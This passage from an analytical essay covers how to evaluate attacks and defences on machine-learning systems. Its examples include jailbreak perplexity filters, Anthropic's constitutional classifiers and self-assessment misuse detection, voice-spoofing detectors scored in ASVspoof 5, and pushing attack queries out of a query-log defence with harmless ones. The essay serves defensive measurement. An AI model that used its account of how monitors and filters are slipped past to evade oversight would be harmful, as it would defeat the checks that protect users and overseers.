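*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko et al., 2024) uses this kind of filter as a rule for comparing attacks. A jailbreak counts only if its word sequences are natural enough, and the comparison also accounts for the computing power each attack needs.

They object to measuring naturalness with a large language model because the score depends on the model chosen and is hard to explain. Instead, they count how often tokens follow one another in a very large text collection. If "the" appears a million times and "weather" follows it 500 times, the probability of "weather" after "the" is 0.0005. They then compute perplexity from these probabilities with the same formula. Anyone can check which pair of words made a prompt look unnatural, and the score is the same whichever model is under attack.

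The researchers set the threshold so that 99.9% of normal text passes. Under this rule, attacks on modern models succeeded less often than earlier papers had reported. After the researchers adapted both kinds of attack to the rule, optimised attacks still did better than attacks written by another language model. The effective attacks tended to use rare word pairs, including some typical of computer code.

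This limit plays the same role as a norm bound for images, but it fits this setting better because a service could run the naturalness filter on every prompt.

A human-written jailbreak can easily pass the filter, because a harmful request can be worded naturally. The 99.9% figure applies only to text like the sample used to set the threshold. If the collection is mostly English, normal sentences in other languages will contain many rare pairs, so the filter will probably reject them more often.

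### Safeguards that check answers and whole exchanges

A filter on the model's answers can block a jailbreak without recognising the trick in the request. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested LlamaGuard as a filter on answers to three kinds of optimised jailbreak across 13 models. The filter cut success rates from 54–77% to 6–18%. It blocked a similar share of answers for each kind (52–56%), because it responded to harmful content rather than the style of the prompt.

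A harmful answer can look harmless on its own. For example, "Use twice as much of the second one" could come from a cake recipe or from instructions for a bomb, and the defender needs the earlier conversation to tell which.

Anthropic's safeguards are an example of the move from checking separate messages to checking whole exchanges. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), was designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden questions. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, though it needed about 23% more computing power.

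Its successor checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that it refuses 500 of every million real exchanges (0.05%), down from about 3,800. Some of those refusals presumably stop real attacks, so the false refusal rate should be slightly lower. Feng's models refused far more harmless requests, but the results aren't directly comparable because requests in a safety benchmark may resemble harmful ones much more than everyday traffic does.

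The low refusal rate depends partly on using two stages. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to the compute required.

Suppose the lightweight check flags 5% of harmless exchanges and 98% of attacks, and the stronger classifier then refuses 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives and 95% of the attacks. Together they refuse 0.05% of harmless exchanges and stop about 93% of attacks. Refusing an exchange only when both checks flag it greatly reduces false alarms, but an attack that the lightweight check misses never reaches the stronger classifier.

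In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is good evidence against a universal jailbreak, but it doesn't rule out attacks that got answers to only some of the questions or got less detailed answers.

### Checks after the answer

Some safeguards run too late to block an answer but can still reveal a user who keeps trying. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude assesses each conversation after it responds. Claude identifies the kind of harm, records whether it refused, and assigns the conversation a priority for human review.

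At a false positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another program, so they don't show how much misuse both missed. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for automatic refusals, but it is more manageable for review, because staff can start with the highest-priority conversations.

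The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. But an input that misled the model is still in its context when it assesses the exchange, and may mislead it again. In the audio study, a similar self-check caught only 28% of injections, although those models were much weaker and the task was different. Keeping a record of flags across conversations would help, because an attacker who tries 20 versions of a request has to avoid a flag on every one.

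These rates don't apply to traffic that never reaches the safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were missing from contractors' exchanges for 11 months. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic evidently doesn't assume that safeguards adequate for its current models will be adequate for the next ones.

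## How to measure robustness once the observer is named

Researchers can misjudge what the attacker has to achieve or what the defender can check, and the two usual mistakes bias the measured success rate in opposite directions.

### Two opposite errors

Requiring the attacker's changes to be imperceptible usually makes the task harder than it is in practice. Attacks that would have worked count as failures, so the system looks more robust than it is. Leaving automatic checks out of the evaluation makes the system look less robust than it is, because attacks that the deployed system would have stopped count as successes.

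Suppose researchers attack a voice login that has no automatic checks, using only changes that nobody can hear, and succeed on 30% of clips. A real attacker only has to sound like a caller on a bad line, and with that much noise the attack fools the model 80% of the time. If the bank has no automatic checks, the attack's real success rate is 80%. Checks that catch 95% of the clips that fool the model would reduce it to 4%, so the published 30% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the bank's risk.

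*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) lists both problems among the reasons published attacks work badly on real systems. This explanation makes sense for the missing checks but not for the imperceptibility rule, because an attacker who can ignore that rule has an easier job. Travers and colleagues recommend that an attack's objective include exactly what the attacker needs to achieve against the whole system.

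### Counting attacks that pass every control

Separate pass rates for each control don't show how many attacks pass them all. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 clips and 900 fool the model. Of those 900, 400 pass a detector and 300 pass a human listener. The number that pass both could be 0, if the detector misses only clips that the listener catches. It could also be 300, if every clip that passes the listener also passes the detector. If the two controls were independent, it would be about

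900 × (400/900) × (300/900) = 133.

If *n* clips fool the model, and *a* of those pass one control and *b* pass the other, the number passing both is at least *a* + *b* − *n* (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, and the error could go in either direction. A very quiet perturbation tends to pass both controls, which pushes the number towards 300. But hiding a change from one observer can expose it to the other. For example, a program can easily find noise between 7 and 8 kHz, which is hard to hear, and the changes needed to get past *WaveGuard*'s best check were loud enough for anyone to notice.

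Researchers can avoid the problem by running every control on the same clips and publishing the count for each combination. The phishing study by Yuan and colleagues did something similar by showing readers only altered pages that had already passed a filter. Even a correct count applies only to the attack that produced the clips, and an attacker who optimises against both controls at once may do better.

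In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could make a classifier of small photographs err without setting off Blacklight, the query-log defence. A black-box attack on a model trained to resist small changes succeeded in all 100 trials without Blacklight and in 13 with it. When the attacker sent 15 rounds of harmless queries between attack steps, the number of successes rose to 19, and the researchers report almost certain success with more than 35 rounds. Their version of Blacklight stored only the last 50 queries, so enough harmless queries would push the earlier attack queries out of the log.

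### Rare attacks and false alarms

If *q* is the share of calls that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that a detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

In the earlier example, with ten attacks among a million calls a day and a 1% false positive rate, only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If each alarm took five minutes to review, the bank would need more than 800 hours of work a day to find nine attacks. Even if the detector caught all ten, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

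Even testing for a rate that low is hard. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* genuine clips, the usual 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*. Confirming a false positive rate of nine in a million would take roughly 330,000 genuine clips without a single false alarm. The evaluation set of ASVspoof 5, a large public test of fake-speech detection, has only 138,688 genuine clips from 737 speakers.

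Many audio papers report an equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine clips it rejects equals the share of fake clips it accepts. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about a commercial detector, cites rates between 0.38% and 0.79% for four competing products on ASVspoof 5 data. These are very good results, but a rate of 0.38% would still produce 3,800 false alarms in a million genuine calls. A bank could change the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the equal error rate doesn't show how many attacks would then get through.

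### Scoring a verifier and a spoof detector together

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in detecting spoofed speech, meaning synthetic or converted speech that imitates a particular person. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of the fifth challenge. A later paper with the same main title (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 53 teams.

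One of its two tracks tests spoof detectors alone. The other tests a complete voice login, which receives a recording and a claimed identity and returns one score. The login should accept the real customer and reject both spoofs and other people speaking normally. Seven of the 16 spoofing attacks in the evaluation include adversarial filters. Malafide is a filter that targets spoof detectors, and Malacopula is one that targets the program that verifies the speaker.

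Earlier challenges scored such systems with a measure called t-DCF. It assumes that a system has a separate speaker verifier and spoof detector, that both must accept the call, and that for any given type of caller their errors are independent. In the clip example, this is like reporting 133 without checking. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed a replacement that looks only at the final decision, so it needs no assumption about how the parts interact:

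cost = α × *P*(customer refused) + (1 − γ) × *P*(ordinary impostor accepted) + γ × *P*(spoof accepted).

ASVspoof 5 sets α to about 1.58 and γ to about 0.84. The weights follow from assuming that 94.05% of callers are customers, 0.95% are ordinary impostors and 5% are spoofs, and that accepting the wrong caller costs ten times as much as refusing a customer. A system that accepts everybody scores 1. One that refuses 3% of customers, accepts 2% of ordinary impostors and accepts 5% of spoofs scores

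1.58 × 0.03 + 0.16 × 0.02 + 0.84 × 0.05 = 0.093.

The best team scored 0.28 when the rules restricted training data, and 0.07 when teams could use outside data and large pretrained speech models. The next four teams under the looser rules scored between 0.11 and 0.14. Under the stricter rules, Malacopula raised the median cost by more than 0.1 among the better half of entries. Adversarial filters remain a problem for newer systems. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) reports that its single combined model gave several of these attacks scores that overlapped with those of real speakers.

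A cost of 0.07 can't be converted back into an attack success rate, because it could mean either that the system accepts 8.3% of spoofs and makes no other errors, or that it stops every spoof and refuses 4.4% of customers. The three error rates therefore need to appear next to the combined score.

The score also depends heavily on how common attacks are. *t-DCF* (2018), which introduced the older measure, describes telephone banking as having many genuine users and few spoofing attacks. If ten calls in a million were spoofs and the other assumptions stayed the same, the error rate for customers would count about 9,900 times as much as the error rate for spoofs, compared with 1.9 times in ASVspoof 5. ASVspoof 5's ratio would be justified at that attack rate only if one accepted spoof cost as much as roughly 53,000 refused customers. At $1 of staff time per refusal, that is $53,000 per fraud,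 which is high but possible for a large transfer.

### Thresholds and data chosen in advance

The organisers calculated each published cost at the threshold that minimised it on the evaluation data, whereas a bank has to choose its threshold before the calls arrive.

The track for stand-alone detectors shows how much this can matter. System T45 had the lowest minimum cost under the looser rules but did very badly at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance. Its scores ranged from 0 to 1, like probabilities, while the threshold assumed a different scale and was about −0.64. Every clip scored above it, so the system would have accepted every fake. Converting the scores to the expected scale largely solved the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that future challenges may rank entries by a measure that penalises such mistakes.

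Fixing the threshold doesn't help if the attacks change. Four of the five leading stand-alone detectors under the looser rules were also tested on older ASVspoof data and on recordings of public figures from the internet. Their equal error rates were between 3.3% and 4.3% on a sample of ASVspoof 5, but above 10% on the other data in all but one case, and as high as 26.6%.

These scores include no human listener. A bank whose staff also review calls would have to measure that control on the same recordings.

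### Who adapts last

Researchers broadly agree that a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works. Travers and colleagues add that an attack claimed to be stealthy should be tested against detectors designed with knowledge of the attack. In both tests, however, whichever side moves second has an advantage.

Suppose an attacker can put noise either above the frequencies of speech or among them, and the defender can run only one check. The table shows a hypothetical attack's success rate.

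| Attack | Check on high frequencies | Check on speech frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency noise | 0% | 90% |
| Noise among speech frequencies | 90% | 0% |

With the same attacks and checks available in each case, an attacker who sees the defender's check before choosing an attack succeeds 90% of the time. The attacker never succeeds if the defender sees the attack before choosing a check, and succeeds 45% of the time if both choose by tossing a coin.

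Which side should move last in a test depends on the claim being tested. The attacker should move last if the claim is that a defence is robust, meaning that no attack beats it, and the detector should move last if the claim is that an attack is stealthy, meaning that no reasonable detector catches it.

An obvious objection to the second rule is that a detector designed after an attack can always beat it. The detector's designers could store a fingerprint of every published attack clip and flag only those clips. It would then catch every attack in the test with no false alarms, but miss any new attack clip. A less blatant version would learn a quirk of one attack program that the program's designers could remove in an afternoon.

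Testing on fresh clips, made after the detector is final, rules out the fingerprint trick but not the quirk. Letting the attacker fix the quirk helps, but the detector's designers can then ask for another turn, and the contest has no natural end. A fair protocol therefore has to specify in advance what each side knows about the other, how much time and computing power each gets, the highest false positive rate allowed, the number of turns, and who takes the last one. The final test should use attacks and genuine inputs that the detector's designers have never seen.

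ASVspoof 5 already does part of this. Attack contributors tuned their attacks against the organisers' verifier and spoof detectors, while the competing teams built their systems without seeing the evaluation attacks. Neither side could respond to the other's final version, so the results are closer to the coin-toss case than to either extreme.

The realistic order depends on who can still make changes. A poster beside a road stays the same after a car's software update. A bank that keeps recordings can run next year's detector on this year's calls, which may identify a fraudster but probably won't recover the money. An attacker who needs to succeed just once only has to beat the detector in use that day.

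### Are researchers too lenient with attacks?

Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers demand near-perfect defences but accept attacks with implausible assumptions. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. The imbalance fits their argument, but it could also occur if most defences fail, as the detectors Carlini and Wagner tested mostly did.

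Their detailed example is more convincing. A 2023 paper describes how a doctor or nurse could look at a patient's records without permission and hide this from a program that checks the hospital's access logs. The attacker makes extra record requests to disguise the improper one. Even the weaker version of the attack assumes the attacker accurately knows 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of about 140. The attacker also needs access to the detection model, and an employee with that access might be able to bypass the program.

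Eykholt and colleagues also object that the usual threat model lets attackers probe a system without the defender responding. A bank limits how many passwords a person can try, but many attack papers allow unlimited attempts against a model. Some papers count only total queries, although a flagged query may set the attacker back far more than an ordinary one.

An assumption that is unrealistic for a particular attacker can still be useful in a test. A white-box attack can find weaknesses that a real attacker might discover more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could make random changes and keep the best ones. Researchers go wrong when they present the white-box success rate as an estimate of how often attacks on a deployed system will succeed.

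### What attackers and companies do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to review. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found simple tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

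This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages near the detector's decision boundary, so it would have excluded a page optimised to be classified as harmless with high confidence. A successful stealthy attack may also never reach an incident database. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their finding that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks in network intrusion detection.

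Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's multi-layer spam detection. The early layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the deep learning models at the end. The decision draws on several layers and doesn't arrive immediately, so a spammer gets little useful feedback. Testing an attack only on the last model would leave out most of the defenses a spammer has to get past.

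Query counts are also an incomplete measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none measured human effort.

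Some real attackers avoid the model's usual input. Eykholt and colleagues describe a 2018 case in which two fraudsters in China made moving faces from photographs and fed them to a face-recognition system through a modified phone that bypassed its camera. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices. A threat model that only limits the size of a perturbation would not have described this attack.

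*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It compared the access that companies allow with the access that six common types of attack require. Every type was possible in at least some companies, but research often assumed that attackers had more access than is realistic, such as an impractical number of queries for black-box attacks.

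The survey measured access rather than attacks. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the sample may not represent industry as a whole. They also asked participants how likely they were to notice an attack, but participants cannot report attacks they missed.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and finds that some of the attacks wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants. In other cases, academics attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. Such demonstrations can expose a serious flaw, but they give little idea of how often anyone will exploit it.

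### What a paper should report

A paper about an attack or a defence should report:

- every control in force, what information it receives, and whether it can act before the harm is done;
- what the attacker needs to achieve, and why any limit on the input would apply in practice;
- how many attempts passed all the controls together, with counts for each combination;
- the false positive rate of each control and of the whole system, the number of genuine inputs tested, and the expected share of attacks;
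- for human observers, the exact question, any training, whether they had the original for comparison, and how often they flagged genuine inputs;
- for systems with memory, success over the whole encounter instead of an average over frames;
- what each side knew about the other, who adapted last, and when the researchers fixed the thresholds;
- the attacker's costs, including queries, flagged queries, accounts, computing and human time.
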